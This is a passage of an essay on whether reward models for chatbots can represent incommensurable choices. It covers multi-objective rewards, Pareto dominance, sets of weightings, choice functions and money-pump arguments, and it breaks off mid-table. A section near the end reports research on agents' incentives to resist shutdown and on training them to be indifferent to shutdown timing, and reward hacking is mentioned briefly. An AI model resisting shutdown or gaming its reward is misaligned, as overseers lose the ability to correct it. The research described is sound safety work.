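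The questions also have weaknesses. Annotators may say yes to an improvement because the question draws attention to it. An uncertain annotator might not know what information would help, and so answer no to all three. Defenders of the ignorance view could say that this describes every supposed case of incommensurability.

A developer can tolerate that last problem, because a pair that survives both improvements is not a tie whichever view is right, and training the model to score the two answers equally would be a mistake. Confusing uncertainty with conflict does more harm. If annotators press "incomparable" because they don't know whether a survival figure is current, Drago and colleagues' model can fit a cluster of such labels only by increasing the spread between its utilities, so it would learn a conflict of values when the annotators were only missing a fact. A separate button for "I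 would need to know more" would keep at least some of those labels out of the training data.

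## Can several reward functions do what one cannot?

Several reward functions can leave two answers unranked, which a single function cannot do, but only if the developer keeps the functions separate. Many models give an answer several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, and then add them into a total that ranks every answer. A less common design keeps several complete reward functions, each of which weighs the same values in a different permissible way, and ranks one answer above another only when every function scores it higher.

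### One score for each value

A *multi-objective reward model* gives each answer a list of scores. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built an influential early one, ArmoRM, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They took a reward model already trained on ordinary comparisons and added a layer that outputs 19 scores, for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They trained this layer to predict ratings as closely as possible, instead of training it on choices. In one of the datasets, each answer had ratings from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty and other qualities. Ratings show how large the difference between two answers is, which a simple choice does not.

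A second small network sets the weight of each score based on the prompt. It can give safety a large weight when the prompt invites a dangerous reply, and almost none when someone asks for help with algebra. The team trained this network on ordinary pairs of chosen and rejected answers, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Most of the 19 scores also rose with answer length, so the team subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each to remove the correlation.

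ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, against 83.6% for the Bradley-Terry model it was built from and 89.3% for a model over 40 times its size. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that ArmoRM ranked first on that benchmark when it was released. Separate scores also make a reward model easier to inspect. If one answer outscores another mostly because it is longer, a developer can see this and change the weights.

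Detailed ratings are expensive to collect, so models trained on them often judge answers less accurately than models trained on plentiful comparisons. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train both kinds together, using a shared network with two outputs: a single score learned from comparisons and a list of scores learned from ratings. With the same ratings data, their 7-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion-parameter baseline. It was also less prone to reward hacking, meaning that high-scoring answers were more often good ones. But the single score alone worked about as well as an average of both outputs. The ratings had improved the shared network during training, and a developer could then ignore the separate scores.

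### The total is one number again

Suppose ArmoRM's second network gives informing a weight of 0.6 and comforting a weight of 0.4 for the cancer patient's question. The blunt answer, which scores 4 for informing and 1 for comforting, gets a total of 2.8. The gentle answer, with scores of 1 and 4, gets 2.2. If the patient had mentioned reading the scan report an hour ago, the network might swap the weights, which would rank the gentle answer first.

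Weights that depend on the prompt are better than fixed weights, because the right reply often depends on the patient. But an answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt, and for that prompt each answer has one total. The proof in the second section therefore still applies, and each prompt gets its own complete ranking.

Other formulas have the same result. *MINT* (2026) rewards balance by taking the lower of two scores. Under this rule, the blunt and gentle answers both get 1, so they count as exactly equal. Raising the blunt answer's informing score from 4 to 5 would leave its overall score at 1, so the improved version would count as no better than the original.

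*Focal Reward* (2026) describes combining a rubric's marks into one reward as a scalarisation problem too. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, fixes the weights on those marks for each type of task. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives every prompt its own criteria and weights, with negative weights for bad behaviour.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) try to avoid a fixed weighted total by sorting the criteria for medical answers into five classes, such as accuracy and completeness, and training on one class at a time. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical prompts with expert-written rubrics, their largest model scored 0.788, compared with 0.762 for training on the weighted total. They attribute the gain to the wider spread of single-class rewards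 (0.16 to 0.20, compared with 0.10 for the total), which separates good answers from mediocre ones more clearly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the GRPO formula they give divides by the spread. Whichever class is active also still gives every answer a single number. The order of the classes changed the results too, so the schedule partly replaces the weights.

Reinforcement learning can also erase the difference between a conflict and a tie. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies training with several rewards at once. The usual method adds the rewards and then standardises the total within each group of answers. Suppose there are two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards, and one answer earns neither reward. The other answer then gets the same push whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO standardises each reward before adding them, so earning both rewards gives twice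 the push of earning one. It raised accuracy on a hard mathematics test by up to 6.3%.

But suppose one answer earns only the first reward and the other earns only the second. Under GDPO, each answer gets 0.71 for the reward it earned and −0.71 for the one it missed, so both total zero, as they would if the answers were identical. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method would distinguish such answers in a group of three, where two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second. With equal weights it doesn't, because the two standardised rewards are still exact opposites and cancel out.

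### Why Pareto dominance is not enough

A developer could keep the scores separate and rank answers only by Pareto dominance. One answer then ranks above another only if it scores higher on at least one measure and lower on none, so the ranking never depends on an invented trade-off between scores. Wang describes how researchers used this method to compare rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. They simulated hundreds of rules and recorded total deaths, differences between regions and how far the organs travelled. They could discard any rule that did worse than another on some measure and better on none, and they left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

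Pareto dominance works well as a filter of this kind, but it leaves too much unranked. Suppose one reply to the cancer patient gives the correct survival figure and scores 9 for informing and 3 for comforting. Another invents a figure and scores 1 and 3.1. Almost everyone would readily choose the first, but neither reply dominates the other, because the second is slightly more comforting.

Adding more scores makes this worse. If two answers had unrelated scores on 19 qualities, the chance that one dominated the other would be 1 in 262,144. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so dominance would be more common, but adding a score to capture one more value would still leave a developer with fewer pairs of answers that could be compared.

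Wang's other objection is that Pareto dominance can't distinguish incommensurability from indifference. Suppose a shopper values an apple at one and a half oranges. Three apples and four oranges are then worth the same as one apple and seven oranges. Another shopper may find the two bundles incommensurable. Neither bundle dominates the other, so the Pareto rule treats both shoppers the same way. Adding one orange to the first bundle would make the indifferent shopper prefer it, but it still wouldn't dominate the second.

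### Ranking only what every weighting ranks

Wang proposes a different use of several functions, based on Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible rankings. The set is a multi-utility representation in which each function gives an overall judgement by combining the values into one number, with slightly different weights. One option is better than another if all the functions rank it higher, and the two are incommensurable if the rankings conflict.

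Wang's example is a choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Suppose Lisbon scores 6 for value for money and 3 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 3 and 6. Suppose also that the permissible weights for value for money are 0.45 and 0.55, with the rest going to architecture.

| Option | Scores | Total at 0.45 | Total at 0.55 | Compared with Barcelona |
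|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 3, 6 | 4.65 | 4.35 | – |
| Lisbon | 6, 3 | 4.35 | 4.65 | Unranked |
| Lisbon, slightly cheaper | 6.2, 3 | 4.44 | 4.76 | Unranked |
| Lisbon, much cheaper | 7, 3 | 4.80 | 5.20 | Better |

A slightly cheaper Lisbon beats the original on both weightings but doesn't beat Barcelona, so the set passes the small-improvement test. A much cheaper Lisbon does beat Barcelona. Under Pareto dominance, it never would, however cheap it became, because Barcelona would still have the better buildings.

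Pareto dominance is the unanimity rule with every weight from 0 to 1 permitted, because an option must then be at least as good on each score taken alone. Narrowing the range of permissible weights leaves fewer pairs unranked. With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, one city beats another when its lead on one score is more than about 1.2 times its deficit on the other. With only one permissible weight, the ranking is complete.

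Averaging the functions would undo this. At the average weight of 0.5, both cities score 4.5, and any discount puts Lisbon ahead. Judging each option by its worst total has the same drawback. Lisbon and Barcelona tie with a worst total of 4.35, but the slightly cheaper Lisbon wins with 4.44. Engineers use such worst-case rules in robust optimisation. Wang distinguishes robust optimisation from the ensemble because it assumes that one set of weights is correct but unknown, while the ensemble assumes that no single set is correct.

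Wang expects every function to rate identical options as equal. Learned functions are unlikely to do this for different answers that are equally good, because their scores almost never match exactly. Two versions of the gentle answer that list the same appointments in a different order might differ by 0.01, in opposite directions on different functions, and the rule would classify them as incommensurable. A developer could check how much an option has to improve before the functions agree. A tiny improvement would be enough for the two gentle answers, while Lisbon's score would have to rise by another two thirds of a point.

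### Who chooses the weightings?

Wang imagines a group of ethicists who are all certain that no precise weights for a set of values are correct. A developer could ask them which weights are reasonable. If they settled on a range from 0.45 to 0.55, the developer would need to check only the two ends, because an option that wins at both also wins at every weight between them. With more values, it is enough to check the corners of the region of reasonable weights.

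A range is easier to defend than a single weight. In self-driving cars, a planning program typically adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort and progress, and engineers tune the weights in test scenarios. Wang notes that no one claims these weights are a defensible ethical judgement. Even with a range, ethicists would still have to explain why 0.45 is reasonable and 0.44 isn't, and most developers have no group of ethicists to ask, though they do have annotators.

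### Fitting the set to annotators' votes

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Micha and colleagues learn a set of reward functions from pairs of answers that several people have judged. They call a set *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair, the weighted share of functions that favour each answer equals the share of annotators who do. If 70% of annotators prefer the gentle answer, functions with 70% of the total weight should score it higher.

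The method trains one function at a time. The first learns to predict the vote shares, and each later one learns from the remaining errors. After each addition, the program adjusts the weight of every function. The method doesn't require sorting annotators into groups or tracking who cast which vote.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward functions can be nearly calibrated, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the number of functions. But finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard, even for a single prompt. They also trained sets of up to eight functions on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On every dataset, sets of two to four functions predicted the vote shares on new prompts better than the best possible single function could, and the gains levelled off at around six functions.

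That benchmark is less demanding than it sounds, because the single function has to predict a 100% to 0% split on every pair. On MultiPref, where the average majority is 63%, a model that always predicted an even split would also beat it, and two functions with exactly opposite rankings would do that. A Bradley-Terry model, which turns one score per answer into a percentage, would have been a harder test.

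The learned functions ranked answers differently, but it is less clear that each one represents a reasonable point of view. In the MultiPref set, the second function's rankings were negatively correlated with those of six of the other seven. The second function learned from the first one's errors, so it may be more a correction to the first than a way anyone weighs values.

A unanimity rule would not suit Halpern and colleagues' sets of reward functions, and they don't propose one. Suppose 75% of annotators choose the blunt answer with the nurse's phone number over the same answer without it. In a calibrated set, functions with a quarter of the weight must rank the answer without the number higher. Unanimity would leave the two answers unranked, although the one with the number is plainly better and the votes against it were probably mistakes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*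 (2026) describes agreement among all annotators as the strongest possible consensus signal. Such agreement is rare in real votes, and even when it occurs, one badly fitted function could leave the answers unranked.

Removing extreme functions would help. Halpern and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated set can stay fairly well calibrated without its outliers, the functions that disagree with the population most often. But a function can mostly agree with the population and still be wrong about the phone number. Requiring only 90% of the weight to agree would allow for a few errors, but it would no longer guarantee transitivity, because "almost better" can form a cycle, as in Hájek and Rabinowicz's example of ten answers.

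Votes also cannot establish which preferences are permissible, so a set of reward functions calibrated to them may include mistakes and omit reasonable weightings that none of these annotators held.

### Letting people keep more than one option

Another approach lets people keep every option they would accept, as in Eliaz and Ok's method for telling a gap from indifference. A *choice function* is a rule for which options a person keeps from any list, and programs can learn one from examples.

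Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, give each option several learned scores and adjust them until the options people kept are the ones that nothing else dominates. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, also learn how many scores are needed. In a later illustration by Benavoli and colleagues, a simulated person has two hidden utilities. The person keeps both an option worth (9.1, 8.9) and one worth (9.5, 3.1), but rejects one worth (7.3, 1.8) when the (9.5, 3.1) option is available. From 100 such choices, the program recovered the shape of both utilities.

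Learned scores avoid the main fault of Pareto dominance because they don't have to represent value for money and architecture separately. If people keep both cities when Lisbon is slightly cheaper but drop Barcelona when Lisbon is much cheaper, separate scores for price and architecture can't explain the second choice, while the totals at 0.45 and 0.55 can explain both. Training on such choices would therefore favor overall weightings, and the data would show how far apart they are.

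The rule that links scores to choices also matters. The reply that asks how much the patient wants to know scores 3 for informing and 3 for comforting. Neither the blunt answer (4 and 1) nor the gentle one (1 and 4) dominates it, so someone who follows Pareto dominance keeps all three. Someone who keeps only answers that are best on at least one score would drop it, although they would keep it against either of the others alone. A developer who assumed this second rule could therefore lose the best compromise. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) sets out the conditions that choices must meet to fit each rule, and the second rule requires less consistency.

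Keeping two options can also mean that they are equally good or too close to tell apart, so a developer would still need to test improved versions of both. So far, the main evidence for these programs comes from simulations and standard datasets, not from annotators comparing long chatbot answers.

### When functions disagree for lack of data

Researchers already train groups of reward models for another purpose, to find out where a reward model is unreliable. The models may start from different random settings or see different samples of the data, but they all estimate the same score. If they disagree about an answer, that answer is probably unlike anything in the training data. Zhang and colleagues list such groups among the standard defences against reward hacking, and note that training several models is expensive.

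Disagreement of this kind should shrink with more labels. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues with a single hidden utility, going from 8 comparisons to 30 narrows the range of plausible curves. But if two functions conflict because they weigh honesty and kindness differently, more labels will only make the conflict clearer.

Agreement among reward models can also mislead. If a developer trained ten ordinary reward models on unlimited data from the phone-number example, all ten would learn the same compromise, scoring the gentle answer between the two blunt ones. The models would then agree completely on two comparisons that had evenly divided the annotators.

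A model can represent both uncertainty about each utility and conflict between utilities. Benavoli and colleagues' program draws a separate band of uncertainty around each utility. If the bands are wide, the developer should collect more labels. If they are narrow and the utilities still favour different answers, more labels won't produce a ranking. Both uncertainty and conflict differ from predicted variance in annotators' opinions, which can be large even when every annotator is certain.

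### The edge of the set

With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, Lisbon is unranked against Barcelona when Lisbon's value for money is 6.66, and better when it is 6.67. In Chang's row of legal careers, a set of functions would mean that no single dollar has to move a career from worse to better, but one dollar would still have to move it from unranked to better.

The model can output the share of functions that favour each option. Suppose every weight from 0.45 to 0.55 is permissible and counts equally. The share that favours Lisbon is 50% at a score of 6, 66% at 6.2, 88% at 6.5 and 100% at about 6.67. A developer could treat scores just below 6.67 as borderline, but would also have to decide where the borderline zone starts. Someone who thinks "permissible" is vague could use several ranges of weights, some wider than others, but would then have to say which widths are reasonable.

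In practice, a sharp edge is less harmful here than in a single score. A small error can reverse the ranking of two options with nearly equal scores, but at the edge of a set it only adds or removes a ranking.

### Training a chatbot on the set

The amount of computation needed depends on how the functions differ. If they are different weightings of the same scores, the model computes the scores once and adds them up with each set of weights, which takes almost no extra computation. Halpern and colleagues' method needs another round of training for every function, and their plan also gives each function its own chatbot.

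Standard reinforcement learning poses a harder problem because it needs one number for each answer. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) handles a similar problem in planning by assigning ranks. It gives rank 0 to every option that no other option beats, removes those options, gives rank 1 to those that no remaining option beats, and so on. This is enough to find the strategies needed there, but the ranks add comparisons that are not in the preferences. In the phone-number example, the improved blunt answer and the gentle answer get rank 0 and the original blunt answer gets rank 1, so the gentle answer ranks above an answer it doesn't beat.

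Training for the worst case would favour a chatbot that flips a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona over one that always recommends the same city, although by the unanimity rule the coin flip is no better than either city. A chatbot that always recommends Lisbon gets 4.35 on the less favourable weighting, and so does one that always recommends Barcelona, while the coin flip averages 4.5 on both weightings.

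A more cautious method would use direct preference optimisation and train only on pairs that all the functions rank the same way. Training would then push the chatbot towards the improved blunt answer and away from the original, but would never directly push it from blunt to gentle or back. This would limit the harm but not remove it, because the implicit reward would still rank every answer, and training on other pairs could still lead it to favour the blunt or the gentle one.

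Halpern and colleagues avoid the problem by training one chatbot for each function. A company could then show users the answers from all the chatbots, merge those answers into one reply, pick the chatbot that best fits a user's stated wishes, or choose one at random with probability proportional to its weight. Showing all the answers preserves the most information. A random choice keeps variety across many users, but each user sees only one answer and can't tell that another was just as defensible.

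One chatbot can also replace many separately trained ones. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train a single model to follow them. During training, a second program keeps shifting the focus towards the weights the model currently handles worst. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model lists some when told to be fully helpful, adds advice about licences when the weights are equal, and refuses when told to be fully harmless. Training took 9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 102 for eleven separate models. On all three pairs of goals, the single model covered a wider range of good trade-offs than the other methods compared.

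Each weighting still gives a complete ranking, so the chatbot does not determine which weightings are permissible. A developer would have to supply them, for example by requesting one reply to the cancer patient with 45% of the weight on informing and another with 55%. If the two replies were much the same, it would hardly matter which one the patient saw. If they differed, the developer could score both with every function in the set to find out whether either was better. Lee and colleagues tested pairs of goals only in steps of ten percentage points, so it is unclear how reliably the model would respond to finer differences.

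## Can a model trained on a single score still recognise a hard choice?

A model trained on a single score can still recognise a hard choice when its job is to give advice. A reward model ranks responses, so it can rank first a response that describes two careers, treatments or policies as on a par, without ranking the options themselves. This is the strongest defence of ordinary reward models, but it fails when the responses are themselves incommensurable, and when a system has to act.

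### Ranking responses without ranking careers

Suppose someone has offers from a law firm and a conservatory and asks a chatbot which to accept. Suppose also that Raz was right, and neither career would be better for this person. A reward model might score three possible responses like this:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Recommends law | 0.5 |
| Recommends music | 0.4 |
| Says that neither career is better overall, explains what each offers, and adds that a small difference in pay shouldn't settle it | 2.0 |

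The scores rank all three responses, but the highest-scoring response does not rank the careers. With β at 0.5, a chatbot that gave the three responses equally often before training would give the third one 92% of the time afterwards. The reward model still ranks law slightly above music as a recommendation, but this hardly matters because the chatbot would rarely recommend either.

The reward model's scores depend on the prompt, so it doesn't have to favour balanced responses to every question. If the person mentions hating legal work, a response that recommends music should score highest. If someone asks whether to prevent the Holocaust or have a piece of cake, a response that calls this a hard choice should score very badly.

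As the first section showed, scoring three options can produce only 13 of the 64 possible sets of verdicts on them. But if a chatbot compares three careers two at a time, the reward model scores the four possible verdicts on each pair instead of the careers. It can score any of the four highest for each pair, so it can reward any of the 64 sets. Some of these sets make little sense, such as a cycle, but nothing in the scoring keeps the verdicts consistent from one pair to the next.

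RLHF assumes that responses can be completely ranked, but not that everything people ask about can be. Wang accepts that an advanced language model can say that a choice is hard and explain which option is better in which respect.

### When the responses are the hard choice

The defence doesn't help with the blunt and gentle answers to the cancer patient, because there the chatbot has to choose between the same two replies that the reward model ranks. The same problem can come up with careers. Two responses might both say that law and music are on a par, but one warns that few clarinettists make a living from playing and the other is more encouraging. Candour and encouragement then conflict, even though both responses handle the original choice well.

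Asking how much the patient wants to know is often a good reply, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because the reward model still has to rank it against the other responses. The question also isn't neutral, since a patient who hears it can guess that the news is bad.

The defence also works only if annotators choose the balanced response when a choice is hard, and they may prefer a decisive one. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer each confident recommendation to the balanced response, and annotators split evenly between law and music. A Bradley-Terry model then scores both recommendations 0.41 above the balanced response. Training would push the chatbot to recommend a career, and a tiny accidental difference in the scores could determine which one.

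Preferring a decisive response can be reasonable, because someone who asks for a recommendation may want one even if the options are on a par. Annotators could also have the opposite habit and prefer balanced responses even when the choice is easy, which would teach the chatbot to call easy choices hard. A developer could test for both habits by showing annotators a decisive and a balanced response of equal length for both hard and easy choices. Annotators who take difficulty into account should prefer the balanced response more often when the choice is hard.

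### When the system has to act

Wang distinguishes AI systems that advise people from those that make decisions. A self-driving car can't just report that two paths are on a par, because it has to take one of them. Its score ranks the paths themselves, so ranking responses is the same as ranking options.

A system that keeps several scores still has to choose. Spizzirri points out that when several options are undominated, the system must pick one when it acts, by using a hidden weighting, breaking the tie arbitrarily or asking a person. Asking works best when decisions are rare and slow. Wang notes that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous and would defeat the purpose of automated driving.

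People can sometimes make the hard choice once, in advance. One rule for sharing donated livers ranked patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Policymakers could debate the size of the penalty, and the rule would then rank the patients for every liver. This makes clear who chose the weighting, although each later decision still depends on a single number.

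Wang argues that a language model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona is not really choosing between them, because it is only playing the part of someone who is. That seems reasonable for advice but less convincing for an agent that can book flights, since it will buy a ticket to one of the cities whatever is going on inside it.

### What language models choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied what language models choose when they are not allowed to give a balanced response. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to reply with only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the models chose each outcome.

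More capable models had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. More capable models also chose more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming complete.

The evidence for transitivity is much stronger than the evidence for completeness. A model that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences but would not be decisive. A model could also settle hard pairs by a fixed habit, as annotators might, and a forced choice can't distinguish that from a preference. Mazeika and colleagues describe decisiveness as only a proxy, and say it is unclear whether it reflects coherent preferences or random arrangements.

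The results also don't show that reward models cause decisiveness, because the comparison is between more and less capable models, which differ in many ways. Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing a reward model with a language model's own values.

Wang criticises other studies that apply methods from economics to language models because they too assume completeness from the start. Studies of moral dilemmas often test which value wins. Buyl and colleagues study cases where a model needs discretion, but they define these as cases where principles conflict. Principles can conflict even when two options are equally good or one is clearly better overall. Wang concludes that none of this work shows that language models can identify incommensurable options.

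As Wang notes, an even split between law and music in a model's probabilities is ambiguous too. Researchers could learn more from the repeated small-improvement test described earlier for annotators, but they would have to check each option order separately, because a model that always picks the first option looks evenly split once the orders are combined.

### Rewarding an agent for having no preference

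Researchers have trained AI agents to behave roughly as if they could not rank some options, but their aim was to stop agents from resisting shutdown, not to help with hard choices. Several theorems suggest that agents will often have an incentive to prevent or cause their own shutdown, but these theorems assume complete preferences. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to train agents that have no preference between being shut down earlier and later. They count an agent as preferring an option if it always chooses it, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random.

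In their main example, an agent collects coins on a small grid. The run ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one, and agents trained on coin value alone nearly always press the button. The new method repeats the run many times and sets the reward for a coin to

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of available lengths, and n is how many times the agent has already chosen that length. The constant λ is 0.9.

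Suppose the agent has made eight long runs and two short ones. The best coin in another long run now earns 0.9³, or 0.73, while the best coin in a short run earns 0.9⁻³, or 1.37. The agent would earn more by switching to a short run, but it can't remember its earlier runs. Its best policy is therefore to press the button with probability one half and then collect the best coin it can reach.

The agents learned to do this. Thornley and colleagues measured how evenly the agents chose between the two lengths, on a scale from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split). Their agents scored 0.99, compared with 0.20 for agents trained on coin value alone. Their agents also collected 90% of the coin value available for the length they chose, while the other agents collected 94%.

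This could still be a tie, because dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run worth the same. In another experiment, Thornley and colleagues left out the division. They kept the coin for one length at a value of 1 and varied the coin for the other from 0.01 to 100. The score for evenness stayed above 0.5 for every value between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a split of about 89 to 11, so making one coin ten times as valuable as the other changed the odds, but the agent still chose each length more than about 11% of the time.

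With a fixed score for each run, the agents would have learned to take the more valuable coin every time. The actual reward is also a single number, but it depends on the agent's earlier choices, so it doesn't rank the options in a fixed order.

The evidence that these agents lack a preference has two weaknesses. Thornley and colleagues define lacking a preference so broadly that the definition would cover an agent that chose one option 99% of the time, and every annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Thornley and colleagues also trained new agents for each coin value, so no single agent compared the original and the improved option with the same alternative.

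*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) later trained each agent on 976 grids and tested it on 200 others. Agents trained with two different algorithms scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for evenness. Both collected 74% of the coin value available for the length they chose, while agents trained on coin value alone collected 67% and 64%.

Cullen and colleagues also trained language models. The October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports that the order of the options was partly responsible for some of the earlier results, so the researchers repeated the experiments with four larger models and shuffled the options. In one prompt, the model could shut down after 50,000 steps and deliver an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or continue to 100,000 steps and deliver one scoring 9 or 7. The aim was for the model to choose the 5 and the 9 about equally often, and never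 the 3 or the 7. On new tasks, the four models almost never chose the weaker work and scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for evenness, compared with 0.06 or less for models trained on the task score alone.

This behaviour comes closer to the small-improvement pattern, since the same model reliably chooses a score of 9 over a 7 when the runs are the same length but doesn't always choose a longer run that scores higher. However, the developers decided in advance which options the model should leave unranked, so the method doesn't show which options people's own values leave unranked.

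*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that these gaps can make an agent lose a lot of value. With the division by m, the agent will keep splitting its choices between short and long runs however many more coins a long run offers. That may be acceptable for an agent that doesn't resist shutdown, but it would be a poor model of most hard choices. Making Lisbon slightly cheaper may not be enough for it to beat Barcelona, but making it much cheaper should be. The version without the division is more realistic, because a large enough difference in value pushes the agent towards one option. A lower λ widens the range in which the agent keeps splitting, much as a wider range of permissible weights leaves more options unranked.

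A developer could perhaps adapt the method to the cancer patient. The reward would compare blunt replies with each other and gentle replies with each other, then favour whichever kind the chatbot had given less often. The chatbot would learn to include the nurse's phone number without learning to prefer bluntness or gentleness. But someone would have to decide which replies count as blunt, whereas the number of steps before shutdown is easy to measure. Each patient would also get a blunt or gentle reply by chance.

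### Predicting that people will find a choice hard

Wang also objects to the defence because predicting which choices people find hard, even accurately, is different from finding a choice hard, which means deliberating about one's aims and how the options compare. A language model could in theory learn to make these predictions, although Wang doubts that this is practical.

To explain why this matters, Wang imagines that Sartre's student easily forms a preference between fighting and staying with his mother. We would think something was wrong with him and hesitate to trust him with important decisions. But Wang points out that people have long used ordinary computer programs to make decisions without expecting them to find anything hard.

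The difference could affect what a chatbot does. A model that has learned that people agonise over choosing between law and music might still say that a $500 raise would settle the choice. When people find a choice hard only because they lack a fact, it might repeat the common reaction, where someone who thought about the choice would look for the missing fact. It might also fail on unfamiliar choices, where it has no human reaction to copy. As an agent, it might say that choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona is hard and then book Lisbon every time.

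Researchers can test for all of these failures without knowing whether the model deliberates. If a model ignored small improvements, responded to large ones and asked for missing facts, even in unfamiliar choices, whether it deliberated would probably make no practical difference to someone who wanted advice. It might still matter for responsibility. Wang suggests that an agent can be accountable for a hard choice only if it resolves it by deliberating instead of picking at random, but adds that most philosophers doubt that AI agents can be accountable at all.

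### Written principles and roles

Tan and colleagues argue that learning a reward suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against one another. For broader uses, they would align an AI system with the standards of its social role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with people's preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate these standards.

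A role can determine who should decide even when it can't determine which option is better. If a good adviser lets patients choose how much they hear, the chatbot should ask them, and nobody has to work out how much comfort honesty is worth.

A role can also set a minimum standard. If the blunt and gentle answers meet it and the dismissive one does not, the scores would be 1, 1 and 0. The equal scores would be accurate because the first two answers are equally acceptable, even if they are not equally good. But the blunt answer with the nurse's phone number would also score 1, so training would no longer reward adding the number.

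In other cases, the same problem mostly reappears within the roles and principles themselves. Wang objects that the norms of a role can lead to incommensurable options. An adviser should be both candid and kind, but the role may not determine how much candour is worth how much kindness. Spizzirri makes the same point about written principles. "Be helpful and harmless" doesn't establish which principle takes priority when the two conflict, so something still has to decide that in each case.

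Constitutional AI trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Wang notes that the reward model combines these principles into one score during training. The principles change the reasons for each choice, but the reward model still learns a complete ranking.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that both preferences and plain text leave out too much. A preference can show that someone ranks honesty above comfort, but not that they value honesty because it makes trust possible. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would record such reasons and separate lasting values from fads and addictions. For example, an assistant might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

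Knowing why a patient values something could make some apparently hard choices easy. If they value bluntness only because it helps them plan, and have already settled their affairs, the gentle answer may be better. But a patient can have good reasons for wanting both candour and comfort, and a record of those reasons would explain why the choice is hard without ranking the answers. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. A developer would still have to turn such a model into a reward to train a chatbot on it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

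## Is it rational to act without a complete ranking?

Acting without a complete ranking is probably rational, provided that people keep track of the options they have already turned down. The main argument against it is that someone with gaps in their preferences can make a series of trades that each seem reasonable and end up with something worse than what they started with. If this argument works, rationality requires a complete ranking, and a reward model that ranks the blunt and gentle answers would be correcting a fault in people's preferences rather than misrepresenting them.

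### Trading down by permitted steps

Suppose someone has an offer of a legal career with a small raise, A+. They have no preference between this and a musical career, B, or between B and the legal career without the raise, A. But they do prefer A+ to A. They know that two offers are coming:

1. They can swap A+ for B.
2. If they do, they can then swap B for A.

Neither swap goes against their preferences, so both seem permissible. But someone who makes both ends up with A, when they could have kept A+ by doing nothing. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, and Chang suggested this version in 1997. Someone who thought A+ and B were equally good would refuse the second swap, because they would prefer B to A.

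The pump does not reliably exploit people, since the person might stop at B, but Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that it still reveals a mistake. It is irrational to end up with A if you knew you could keep A+ for free, and if a series of choices is irrational, at least one choice in it must be. The second swap is not irrational, because A+ is gone by then and the person has no preference between B and A, so the mistake must be the first swap. Whether that swap is rational cannot depend on what the person does later, so it is a mistake even if the person stops at B.

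This gives a rule of precaution that people should not give up an option if doing so could leave them with something worse and could not leave them with anything better. The rule protects people from the first money pump but exposes them to another. Suppose someone has an offer of a legal career and no preference between law and music, even if one of them costs a dollar or two. They know they will get four offers in turn, and that accepting one ends the trading.

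| Offer | Result of accepting | Advice under the precaution rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law, minus $1 | Accept |
| 2 | Law, minus $2 | Accept or refuse |
| 3 | Music | Accept |
| 4 | Music, minus $1 | Accept or refuse |

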